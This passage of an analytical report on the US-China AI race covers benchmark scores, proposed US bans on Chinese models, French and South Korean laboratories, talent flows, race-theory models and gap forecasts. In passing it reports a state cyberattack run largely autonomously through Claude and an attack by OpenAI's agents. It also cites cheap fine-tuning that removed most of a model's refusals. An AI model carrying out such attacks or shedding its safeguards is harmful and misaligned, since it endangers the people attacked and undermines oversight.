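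Some Chinese military researchers consider R1 too large for small drones and say that the V3 variant sometimes assigned targets too aggressively. Police forces mostly use DeepSeek to draft documents, and most of their more ambitious projects are pilots.

Governments also use each other's models. Anthropic concluded with high confidence that Chinese state hackers had used Claude for a largely autonomous cyberattack, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026). In September Reuters found that an American government website used an Alibaba model to search proposed regulations. Neither case is strong evidence of which country has the better models.

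### Proposals to restrict Chinese models in the United States

The House committees want to ban Chinese models from federal systems, federal contract work and the riskiest parts of critical infrastructure. A government order already bars DeepSeek from civilian agencies' systems. The committees also propose an American open-weight programme and a register of AI components in software. Congress has not enacted any of their 12 recommendations, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*.

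The administration has considered milder measures for private companies. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters story published by Hindustan Times in November, describes a plan to make companies such as Airbnb state on their websites that they use Chinese models. Earlier options included sanctions and legal liability for American hosts, according to The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*. In July the White House reportedly preferred banning particular models to a general ban.

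Some evidence supports the security case. The committees cite researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. They also cite a test in which $4,400 of computing reduced the refusal rate of Z.ai's newest open model from about 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent. But they didn't find that Airbnb, DoorDash or Cursor had suffered an attack or a leak because of a Chinese model. Banning American businesses from using these models also wouldn't stop a foreign hacker from downloading them.

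Opponents also argue that a ban would hurt American companies. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* asks how a ban would treat a Chinese model that an American start-up had improved. It also notes that Hugging Face used a Chinese open model to investigate July's attack by OpenAI's agents, after hosted models blocked the work. Companies on both sides have commercial interests. Microsoft and Google, which sell access to open models, signed a letter against restrictions. OpenAI signed too, but The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI and Anthropic were privately lobbying for limits.

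A ban on Chinese models would probably do little to slow Chinese laboratories, which earn almost nothing when Americans run their models on American machines. Their larger losses would be in API sales and influence over developers. American users would need a replacement, and the best American open-weight model ranked tenth in the list the committees consulted, behind six Chinese ones. Cursor has told the committees that it will explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", so the threat of restrictions may already be changing what companies choose.

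## Competitors outside the United States and China

No country outside the United States and China has a model near the frontier. France and South Korea come closest. In late October the best American model scored 58 on the Artificial Analysis index and the best Chinese model scored 46. France's best scored 26, and South Korea's would probably have scored about 19. The French laboratory trained on 3,800 advanced chips and the South Korean one had 768, which largely explains why neither is at the top. Chips don't explain the ranking within South Korea, though, where a start-up with fewer than 30 people beat LG and SK Telecom.

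### Scores on two scales

Artificial Analysis replaced its tests on 28 October, so August scores can't be compared with November scores. Questions that are private or have hidden answers now carry 60 percent of the weight, according to *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

| Country | Model | August version (v4.1.1) | Version 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
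| United States | Claude Opus 5.5 | | 58 |
| United States | Claude Opus 5 | 63 | |
| China | Kimi K3.1 Pro | | 46 |
| China | GLM-5.3 | 60 | 32 |
| France | Mistral Large 4 | | 26 |
| South Korea | Motif 3 | 47 | about 19 (estimate) |
| South Korea | Solar Pro 4 | 42 | 14 |
| United Arab Emirates | K2-V2 | 14 | |

The estimate for Motif 3 is based on GLM-5.3 and Solar Pro 4, the two models with scores on both versions. Each lost 28 points, and Motif 3 would score 19 if it lost as many. Two models are limited evidence, but the order is consistent with Artificial Analysis (2026), which on 6 October called Mistral Large 4 the most intelligent model from outside the United States and China. Mistral Large 4 scored 38 then, on an intermediate version of the index.

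The change of tests also explains much of the recent growth in the American lead. On this index, the gap between the best American and Chinese models grew from 3 points in August to 18 in late November. IT之家 reports that the best open-weight model was 3 points behind the leader on the last version before v5 and 12 points behind on v5. So about 9 of the 15 extra points came from the harder tests, and the other 6 appeared after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2.

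### France's one laboratory

Mistral, a Paris company founded in 2023 by former Google DeepMind and Meta researchers, is the only French contender. Its Large 4 model has a trillion parameters, of which about 50 billion are active for each token. Gerke reports in *Large 4* that Mistral trained the model on 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. If each chip is equivalent to 2.5 H100s, the cluster would need about six and a half months for a training run the size of Epoch's estimate for GPT-5.

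Samsung Electronics led a €3 billion funding round for Mistral in September, according to News.at's *Mistral Large 4*. Mistral calls it the largest equity round by any European technology company, but it is about a twenty-fifth of what Anthropic raised when it went public. The money came too late to pay for Large 4, which Mistral previewed on 6 October. Mistral is also borrowing $830 million for a data centre near Paris, according to heise online's *Mistral AI*.

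After the preview, Mistral gave Large 4 three more weeks of reinforcement learning and published its weights on 29 October. Mistral's own results are much more favorable than the index. According to *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026), a Russian news report, Mistral claims that the model leads all open-weight models on two coding benchmarks, FrontierCode 2.0 and Terminal-Bench 4.0.

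Artificial Analysis' scores make that hard to believe. Raschka (2026), who catalogues model designs, calculates a coding score of 18.9 for Large 4, weighting FrontierCode at 60 percent and Terminal-Bench at 40. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 28 percent on FrontierCode. If Large 4 had matched that, FrontierCode would have contributed 16.8 of its 18.9 points, and the model would have scored only about 5 percent on Terminal-Bench, where Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 67. Mistral may have used different settings.

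Mistral competes on price and control. It charges $0.70 per million input tokens, less than a tenth of what Anthropic charges for Fable 5.2, and customers can run the model on their own machines.

### South Korea's contest

The South Korean government is running a contest among AI developers, which it announced in June 2025. It chose five of 15 teams that August and planned to eliminate the weakest about every six months. *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026) puts the total budget for chips, data and recruitment at about $350 million.

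Four teams published new models in July, and in August Money Today (2026) reported their scores on the same version of the index: 47 for Motif, 37 for Upstage, 35 for SK Telecom and 31 for LG. Motif had raised only $17 million. Kan and colleagues estimate that the computing for Motif 3, including experiments, cost about $15 million at today's prices. They consider Motif 3 the best open-weight model from outside China at that time.

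These four teams are the nearest thing to a controlled comparison in this field, because they worked in the same country, under the same rules, and all received chips from the government. SK Telecom's model has 688 billion parameters, more than twice Motif 3's 314 billion, and both LG and SK Telecom are much richer than Motif. Motif's lead of 10 to 16 points must therefore come mostly from something other than model size or money, such as skill, better data or closer attention to the tests.

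The last possibility is serious. Critics suspect that developers tune models for public benchmarks, and the index uses mostly English text, as *'독파모' 후발주자 모티프의 이변* (Kyunghyang Shinmun, 2026) points out. The government eliminated Motif despite its score. *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut in national AI* (Lee, 2026) reports that a vice minister cited weaker results on usability. Kan and colleagues call the decision baffling, partly because users knew which company had made each model and could have favoured the famous companies.

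LG defends its low score as a result of building a larger model. Its research co-head said that small models alone could not close the gap with the global leaders and that slower improvement was part of the process (안 and 서, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지*). If he is right, LG should overtake the smaller models once it has enough chips.

Motif also shows how cheaply a developer can follow the leaders. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and training compute in 2024, the year before it released o3. Motif 3 came out 15 months after o3 and cost about 0.3 percent of that amount. Artificial Analysis' *Solar Pro 4 vs. o3* puts o3 at an estimated 31 on the August version, 16 points below Motif 3. If methods improved threefold a year, the cost of matching o3 would have fallen only five- to ninefold in the year and a half to two years between the two efforts. At the 16-fold annual catch-up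 rate from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute researcher, it would have fallen 64- to 256-fold, much nearer to the actual ratio of about 330. That ratio exaggerates the saving on any one model because OpenAI's total covered every model and failed experiment that year.

South Korea's sovereign model project originally aimed for about 95 percent of the performance of the leading models. That target means little without a fixed test, since Solar Pro 4 had two thirds of the top score in August and a quarter of it on version 5. Lee (2026), in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, reports that officials now admit the landscape has changed, particularly since Claude Mythos. From March 2027 the government plans to put 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) into a separate frontier programme. At about $40,000 each, that would buy some 87,000 of Nvidia's B300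 chips if none of it went to buildings, electricity or staff. The remaining teams get about 1,000 of the older B200s this half-year. South Korea will therefore soon provide better evidence of how much chips matter than it has so far.

### Countries with only some of the inputs

The United Arab Emirates has money, cheap energy and a government that wants AI. In May 2025 it agreed with Washington to build a 5-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi, largely for American cloud companies. Its own models are far behind. Artificial Analysis' *K-EXAONE vs K2-V2* lists K2-V2, from Abu Dhabi's AI university, at 14 on the August version of the index, compared with 22 for LG's older K-EXAONE. The better-known Falcon models focus on small devices and Arabic, according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next*. The low score therefore partly reflects what Emirati developers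 tried to build. They also need American licences for their chips.

Canada trained many of the researchers who developed modern AI. Its best-known AI laboratory, Cohere, sells models that companies can run privately and is not trying to build the most capable model. Cohere's recent deal with the German company Aleph Alpha is aimed at European customers who want independence from American suppliers.

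Britain has no independent frontier model. Google bought DeepMind, a world-class London laboratory, in 2014, and Google DeepMind now builds Gemini. Every index counts Gemini as American, so part of the American lead is the work of researchers in London.

Japan has several developers, including Preferred Networks and Rakuten, which concentrate on Japanese business customers. Sakana AI, founded by former Google researchers, claims that its Fugu Ultra matches Anthropic's Mythos. But Fugu Ultra works by calling models from American laboratories, so it would presumably lose most of its ability if those laboratories withdrew access.

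### Where researchers come from and where they work

The United States attracts researchers from nearly all of these countries. The Dong-Ilbo's *South Korea advances in global AI race* (2026), which summarises Stanford's AI Index, ranks India first among the countries that lose the most AI professionals to the United States, followed by Iran, Canada, Britain, Bangladesh and South Korea. The ranking doesn't adjust for population, which partly explains India's place, but Canada and Britain rank third and fourth with much smaller populations.

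Money alone doesn't easily reverse the outflow of researchers. The South Korean government offered each team in its contest about $1.4 million to recruit researchers from overseas, but only Upstage accepted. Kan and colleagues think Motif may now have to leave the country to find capital and chips.

China is the exception, because it trains enough researchers to supply both itself and the United States. The *Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, from the Paulson Institute's former think tank MacroPolo, traced researchers who had papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Among the top fifth of researchers in 2022, 47 percent had taken their first degree in China and 18 percent in the United States. However, 42 percent worked in the United States and 28 percent in China, up from 11 percent in China in 2019.

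Those figures are now four years old, and the trend probably continued. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent*, found that more than half of the researchers on DeepSeek's papers had never left China to study or work. A shortage of skilled people is therefore unlikely to explain China's lag. American laboratories are more vulnerable to a shortage because they depend on foreign researchers, who could go home or stop coming.

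### Which inputs seem to matter

Laboratories seem to need both chips and capital to reach the frontier. Mistral, with 3,800 chips, is 32 points behind the best American model on version 5 of the index. Judging by the Emirati models, neither chips nor capital is enough by itself. The South Korean contest suggests that, among laboratories with few chips, the quality of the team matters more than the size of the budget.

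The effect of a home market is harder to judge. French and South Korean laboratories compete at home with ChatGPT and Claude, while Chinese ones mostly don't, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't sell their services in China. That protection may help Chinese laboratories find their first customers. South Korea will have trouble giving its own laboratories the same protection. Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, expects local companies and public institutions to drop the national models as soon as a stronger domestic one exists, and the same reasoning applies to a stronger foreign one.

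The table above has scores for only five countries, too few to separate the effects of chips, capital, talent and a home market. A regression would have to estimate four coefficients and a constant, and five parameters can fit five data points perfectly even if the inputs have no effect. The inputs are correlated too, since the United States and China have the most of nearly everything. The cases also aren't independent, because Mistral and Motif train on American chips and can use methods that Chinese laboratories publish. Their results are therefore weak evidence of what France or South Korea could do alone.

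### What partners bring to the American lead

These countries matter more as suppliers than as rivals. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only seller of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on chips, and the Dutch government has never let it ship one to China. Japan has restricted exports of 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment since 2023. If either government relaxed its export controls, the Chinese chipmaker SMIC could make better chips, and the American advantage in compute would shrink even if American law stayed the same.

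South Korea's strength is memory. Samsung and SK Hynix make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, which Nvidia needs for every AI chip it sells. But South Korea needs Nvidia's processors, because its own chip designers remain well behind. Kan and colleagues believe that Nvidia, as it deepens its role in South Korea's data centres, has likely secured large volumes of memory from SK Hynix at favourable prices for 2027. If so, SK Hynix's shareholders are paying for part of the country's AI ambitions.

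The largest of those ambitions is a $919 billion plan for 8.4 gigawatts of data centres by 2029 and 18.4 gigawatts by 2035. The 2029 target equals about a third of China's present capacity. Kan and colleagues expect much of the computing power to go to Anthropic or OpenAI. Data centres in Malaysia have similarly added to Chinese computing power, which is why the November rule on rented chips applies to them. A host country can strengthen the United States or China without building its own frontier model.

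Partners also choose whose models to depend on, and both American and Chinese models carry risks. In June, Washington cut off foreign users of Anthropic's best models, which gave European customers a reason to want a local supplier, and Mistral has sold itself as one. Chinese models are cheap and open, but the next version may be closed, as Alibaba's Qwen4-Max was. A hosting business with more than $20 million a year in revenue must also negotiate with Moonshot before it sells access to Kimi K3.

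South Korea's sovereign AI contest shows how difficult it is to avoid foreign technology. The government disqualified Naver, an early favourite. The Korea Herald's *LG, SKT, Upstage advance in Korea’s sovereign AI project* reports that officials objected to its fine-tuning of foreign models, while Kan and colleagues say the problem was only that Naver had used parts of Alibaba's Qwen to process images and sound. Korea JoongAng Daily's *LG AI Research discloses details of K-Exaone* (2026) describes claims that Upstage's model resembled Zhipu's and that SK Telecom's had a configuration similar to DeepSeek's. The government later accepted foreign designs as long as the teams trained every part themselves.

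## Theories of technological races, and forecasts of the gap

Theories of technological competition differ on whether a lead of six or seven months can last. A small lead might grow into a large one if AI speeds up AI research, but it should stay small if followers can copy cheaply, however much the leader spends. The record since 2023 fits the copying theory better, but the theories differ most about periods when the American laboratories have clearly accelerated, and the public scores don't yet cover one. Outside analysts mostly expect the gap to widen in 2027, though earlier forecasts of the gap did badly enough to justify some caution.

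### When AI speeds up its own research

A model that helps with research helps its developer build a better model, which then helps more. *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026), a yearly survey by an AI investor, gives a small working example. The researcher Andrej Karpathy set up an agent that works overnight, editing a model's training code, running five-minute experiments on one chip and keeping the improvements it finds.

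Whether the leader pulls away depends on the follower's progress. If better models speed up research equally in both countries and China is seven months behind, China goes through the same acceleration seven months later. The lag stays at seven months, but the gap in points grows because the leader improves more in that time. On Epoch's index, seven months is worth 8 points at a pace of 14 points a year, and 16 points at 28.

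The lag grows only if the follower moves more slowly from the same starting level, for example because it has fewer chips for its AI agents to run experiments on. If its speed is a fraction f of what the leader's was at that level, then

growth in the lag = 12 × (1/f − 1) months per year of the leader's progress

With f = 0.8, the lag grows by three months a year.

Compounding should also make the best score rise faster each year, which had not happened on Epoch's index by June 2026. The average lag was about two months longer for the levels Chinese laboratories matched in 2026 than for those they matched in 2025. Because the best score has not accelerated, the growing American advantage in chips explains this increase better than compounding does, though with only eight lags it could also be chance. Any effect of this year's rise in automated research would appear mostly in later scores.

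### When followers copy cheaply

A follower saves the cost of ideas that fail, can read published methods and can train on the leader's outputs. The further behind it is, the more it has to copy. The economists Richard Nelson and Edmund Phelps proposed an equation of this kind in 1966. A version for AI models is

change in the gap per year = v − u − k × G

where G is the gap in points, v is the leader's speed, u is the speed the follower could reach alone and k is how fast copying closes the gap. The gap stops changing when it reaches (v − u)/k, and the lag is then

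lag in months = 12 × (1 − u/v) / k

For example, if v = 14 points a year, u = 7 and k = 1, the gap settles at 7 points, or six months. A larger initial gap shrinks towards 7 points.

This resembles what happened. Chinese laboratories took about 14 months to match GPT-4, and since then the lag has mostly been between four and nine months. It has not disappeared or grown as much as the difference in chips would suggest. But u and k are invented values that give roughly the observed lag, and nobody has measured either.

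The equation is more useful for 2027, because the November chip rule should reduce u and the American defences against distillation should reduce k.

| Change | Lag after one year | Lag in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months | 6 months |
| The follower is half as fast alone (u = 3.5) | 8 months | 9 months |
| Copying works half as well (k = 0.5) | 8 months | 12 months |
| Both | 11 months | 18 months |

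Halving either value is probably too severe an assumption, since smuggled chips, stockpiles and published research remain available. But the table shows that a year may be too short to see the full effect.

A steady lag is consistent with both easy copying and a compounding process in which China follows the same path. The two theories predict different lags if American progress accelerates. If the leader doubled its speed and the follower's own speed stayed the same, the equation predicts that the lag would rise from six months towards nine. If the follower's models also sped up its research, the lag should stay at six months.

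### When adoption matters more than invention

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries gain power more by spreading a general-purpose technology throughout their economies than by inventing it first. In the late nineteenth century Germany led the new chemical industry, but the United States became the leading economy. Ding's explanation is that a large supply of ordinary engineers allowed machine tools and standardised production to spread through many American industries. He makes a similar argument about Japan, which led in consumer electronics and some kinds of chips in the 1980s but did not overtake the United States.

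Ding's theory concerns which country gains more from AI, regardless of who builds the best model, so it has no implication for the lag. When Airbnb runs Alibaba's Qwen, for example, the American economy gets most of the benefit.

The usual adoption figures are therefore poor tests of Ding's theory, which is about how widely each country's companies use AI of any origin. Chinese models' share of traffic on OpenRouter and American companies' lead in revenue both measure whose models people use. Benaich cites an OpenAI study in which use of the company's agents grew fastest among people who aren't developers, including staff in legal, sales and recruiting departments. That is the right kind of evidence, but it covers only one company's product.

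The historical cases took decades, so three years of data can neither confirm nor refute the theory. People who worry about a race mainly question whether AI resembles machine tools. If the first very capable AI could do most research by itself, its owner might gain a decisive advantage before the technology spread.

### Why close rivals take more risks

In *Racing to the Precipice*, a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) assume that whoever builds the first powerful AI wins the race. Their model shows how the size of a lead affects how careful the leader is.

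Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works well with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. When e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

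Suppose two teams with full enmity have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2, and both know it. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, its score is 1.0. The follower can beat that by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2. It will do so, because this gives it almost a 20 percent chance of success and losing is worth nothing to it. The leader therefore has to cut its safety to 0.3, which raises its score to 1.2, the most the follower can score even with no precautions. The chance of disaster is then 70 percent. If the follower's capability had been 0.7, the leader could have chosen a safety level of 0.8, with a 20 percent chance of disaster.

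The general rule follows from the follower's choice. Let Δ be the difference in capability. To win, the follower must accept a safety level just below s − Δ, which is also its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, it gets s × (1 − e). Competing is worthwhile only if s − Δ > s × (1 − e), which means s > Δ/e. The leader is therefore safe from a challenge at

s = Δ/e

or at full safety if Δ is larger than e. A small lead or a hated rival makes the leader careless.

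More information can make this worse. The table applies the paper's formulas to µ = 2.

| Chance of disaster | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In the top row, two teams that know neither their own capability nor their rival's each have an even chance of winning. If one cuts its safety by a small amount x, its chance of winning rises by x/2, but its risk of causing a disaster rises by the same amount, so neither gains by cutting. A team that knows only its own capability sets its safety at half that capability. Weak teams therefore take more risk than strong ones, but the strong team usually wins. When both teams know both capabilities, even a strong team has to cut its safety if its rival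 is just behind.

In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought real AI research was close to the case where nobody knows anything, because nobody knew how hard AI was to build. Public leaderboards have since moved AI research some way towards the opposite case.

In the model, a leader's precautions depend on the size of its lead compared with the time full precautions would take. OpenAI's two training pauses in 2026 delayed it by 25 days, far less than the American lead of six or seven months over China. But in July Anthropic's best model was only about three weeks ahead of OpenAI's, so the pressure to skip precautions came mainly from other American laboratories. The year or two of slower progress that Amodei proposed would be longer than the lead over China. If full precautions took 12 months and the lead was seven, a leader with full enmity would take only seven-twelfths of them.

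The model assumes that the race happens once, the winner takes everything, and no team can copy another. In practice, the top AI model has changed about every seven weeks and the race has continued. Anthropic and OpenAI also paused parts of their training while they were nearly level, although the model predicts they would cut precautions. Perhaps they expected an accident to hurt them more than losing a month would, or their enmity is lower than in the model's worst case.

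### Who is held back when a laboratory withholds a model

An American laboratory can also try to protect a lead by keeping its model's weights private. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, points out that this delays only people who have no other way to get a similar model. A state agency or a well-funded rival can steal the weights, distil the hosted model or use a comparable foreign one, but the volunteers who maintain open-source software often can't.

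In Commey's model, each group finds an adequate substitute for the withheld capability at a constant rate λ per year. The chance that a group still has none after t years is e^(−λt), which is also the average fraction of the capability that a public release would add for that group. In the baseline, λ is 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, so adversaries wait 1.05 years on average and defenders wait 1.43. After one year, a release would add 39% of the capability for adversaries and 50% for defenders, so withholding has held back defenders more.

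That alone doesn't justify a release. Petty criminals have no substitutes either, and nobody can recall published weights. Commey compares four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions:

| Policy | Share of combinations in which it is best |
|---|---|
| Open weights with safeguards | 43.6% |
| Early access for chosen defenders, then open weights | 31.3% |
| Controlled access only | 18.3% |
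| Open weights with few restrictions | 6.8% |

These shares are not probabilities, and they depend heavily on the range of assumptions. Controlled access is best in 7.7 percent of combinations if the ranges are narrower and in 32.3 percent if they are wider. All the values are illustrative.

The American lag figures bear on the second policy. Early access helps only if defenders put the model to work before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. With defenders deploying at rate d and a head start of τ years, the chance of this is

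P = d / (d + λ) × (1 − e^(−(d + λ)τ))

In Commey's baseline, an average defender needs about five months (d = 2.5), and a one-year head start works 70 percent of the time with λ = 0.95. If the adversaries are Chinese laboratories that catch up after 6.5 months on average (λ of about 1.85), the chance falls to 57 percent, and a head start longer than a year adds almost nothing. With the same catch-up time, a head start of two months, the time between Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April and the release of Claude Fable 5 in June, would work only 30 percent of the time.

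Commey warns that an adversary could need much less time than the lag between release dates, since it could steal a model. Some defenders who can download a model can't run it. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights 11 days after announcing it, but recommends running it on at least 64 AI chips, which few small defenders have. Laboratories' judgement is a poor guide to which policy is best, because they earn revenue from restricted access whether or not it makes anyone safer.

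### How earlier forecasts did

Benaich's previous survey, *The State of AI 2025* (Air Street Press, October 2025), predicted that a Chinese laboratory would top a global leaderboard within a year. DeepSeek-R1 had narrowly beaten OpenAI's o1 on several tests, including a mathematics competition on which it scored 79.8 percent to o1's 79.2. State of AI Report's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* argued that when gaps are that small, whether one laboratory overtakes another depends on release timing. By its criteria, a lead would count only if the leaderboard covered broad ability, rather than one kind of task, and the lead survived routine updates.

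The State of AI Report nevertheless counted the forecast as correct, because Kimi K3 reached first place on Arena's web-development board in July. The forecast failed the page's own test. In mid-October, Kimi K3 was 14th on Arena's list for front-end development and 16th overall, according to IT之家's *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜* (2026). No Chinese model ranked higher overall. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 fell from third place on the Artificial Analysis index in July to ninth by mid-September as American companies released new models.

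Benaich's forecasters are among the few who publish their full record. State of AI Report counts 53 percent of the 59 predictions made between 2018 and 2024 as hits, but only 38 percent of the predictions on geopolitics. For the ten predictions made in 2025, PyTorchKR's *AI 현황 보고서(State of AI) 2026* (2026) lists two hits (one of them the leaderboard forecast), five partial hits and three misses.

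The gap on Arena was wider in 2026 than in early 2025, although Stanford's AI Index, which used Arena, concluded in 2026 that the performance gap had "effectively closed". Heffernan notes that DeepSeek-R1 was only 5 points behind in February 2025. The gap was 39 points in March 2026 and 37 in mid-October. Without the October leader, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which was available to only some users, the October gap would have been 19 points.

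Chinese developers were more pessimistic. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Tang Jie of Z.ai warned that the gap might be widening, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*. But the gap narrowed on Epoch's index, where the best Chinese model was 6.9 points behind when Kimi K2.5 came out later that month and 5.2 points behind when Kimi K3 came out in July.

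In July, Srinivas Padmanabhuni of the testing company AiEnsured told NDTV that open models' lag had fallen from ten months to four and that "soon there won't be a gap at all". He was citing UK AISI's cybersecurity results, but he compared the top of the 2025 range (six to ten months) with the bottom of the 2026 range (four to seven). The midpoint fell from 8 months to 5.5. He gave no date for the gap to close, so his forecast can't be scored.

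### Forecasts still open

| Forecaster | Date | Forecast | When it can be scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justin Lin, then head of Alibaba's Qwen models | January 2026 | Under 20% chance that a Chinese company passes OpenAI or Anthropic in three to five years | 2029 to 2031 |
| Yao Shunyu, Tencent | January 2026 | China could catch up in three to five years | 2029 to 2031 |
| Elon Musk | June 2026 | A Chinese model matches Anthropic's Fable in early 2027 | End of March 2027 |
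| Tang Jie, Z.ai | June 2026 | It "won't take that long" | End of 2026 |
| Nick Patience, Futurum Group | November 2026 | The gap widens through 2027 | End of 2027 |
| Paul Triolo, DGA-Albright Stonebridge | December 2026 | 2027 is the critical year for Chinese chips | End of 2027 |
| Tian Feng, formerly of SenseTime | December 2026 | Limits on computing are not decisive | No date |

Lin's forecast deserves some weight because it was unfavorable to his own team. At the same conference, executives said that American computing infrastructure was ten to a hundred times as large as China's, and that Chinese companies had to concentrate their chips on current projects. Yao, who had worked at OpenAI, was more hopeful but considered the lack of advanced chipmaking machines the main obstacle.

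Musk and Tang disagreed less than their exchange suggests. Claude Fable 5 came out on 9 June, so a Chinese model that matched it between January and March 2027 would be seven to ten months behind. All eight completed lags on Epoch's index since late 2024 were short enough to meet Musk's deadline, and four were short enough to meet Tang's. In July, Kimi K3 scored 5.2 points below Fable. Chinese models had gained 12.5 points over the previous year, and at that pace they would reach Fable's score by mid-December 2026. The uncertainty in K3's score alone moves that date by more than two months either way. Tang reversed his January view within half a year, after Z.ai's models had improved, but GLM-5.5, the model most likely to prove him right, is late. Hindustan Times, which reported the exchange, wrote that the usual six-month lag may soon lengthen.

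GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, is another fixed target. With a lag of 6.5 months, a Chinese model would match it in early November. With the nine months that Ahmed thinks the lag may reach, one would match it in late January 2027. A match around February 2027 would mean a lag of about ten months, longer than any of the eight completed lags. Kimi K3 was 4.4 points below GPT-5.5 Pro on Epoch's index. Epoch's September scores came too early to cover November's Chinese flagship models.

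In comments to CNBC relayed by the Vietnamese news site VietnamPlus, Patience gave the most detailed argument for a wider gap. He considers the November rule more important than earlier ones because it targets rented chips, Chinese laboratories' main workaround. He expects it to affect the largest training runs most and small open-weight models much less, since China may have enough chips of its own for the small models. But if American defences against distillation work, the small models will also improve more slowly. He expects the gap to keep widening until Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers can supply enough chips.

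Neil Shah of Counterpoint Research also expects the problem to be training models rather than running them. He thinks Chinese models will stay competitive in text, coding and business software but fall behind in video, robotics and agents, where training needs tens of thousands of closely connected chips. If he is right, an index built mainly on text and coding could miss much of the widening of the gap. The Shanghai-based investor quoted in Hindustan Times also warns that engineers may leave laboratories that run short of chips. Their departure would slow Chinese research further and take longer to reverse than a chip shortage.

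Triolo expects a test of whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs, but he does not predict the result. He told VOA that China's ability to train larger models also depends on how much computing its developers can still get from their Nvidia chips. Kyle Chan of Brookings proposes a clear measure, the performance of Chinese models trained entirely on Chinese chips. He thinks developers that have already adapted to those chips will have a head start.

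Tian disagrees about the importance of chips. He told Global Times on 4 December that "computing restrictions are not a decisive constraint on model breakthroughs", because Chinese companies are combining advances in chips, models and software. His claim has some support, since Chinese laboratories have stayed closer to American ones than one would expect from their computing power. But he was commenting on MiniMax's M4, which MiniMax adapted for Chinese chips only for inference, and the same article cites experts who call the limited supply of advanced computing an objective challenge. Tencent's and Alibaba's warnings to investors also weaken his claim. It would be much stronger if a Chinese laboratory trained a model near the frontier on Chinese chips alone.
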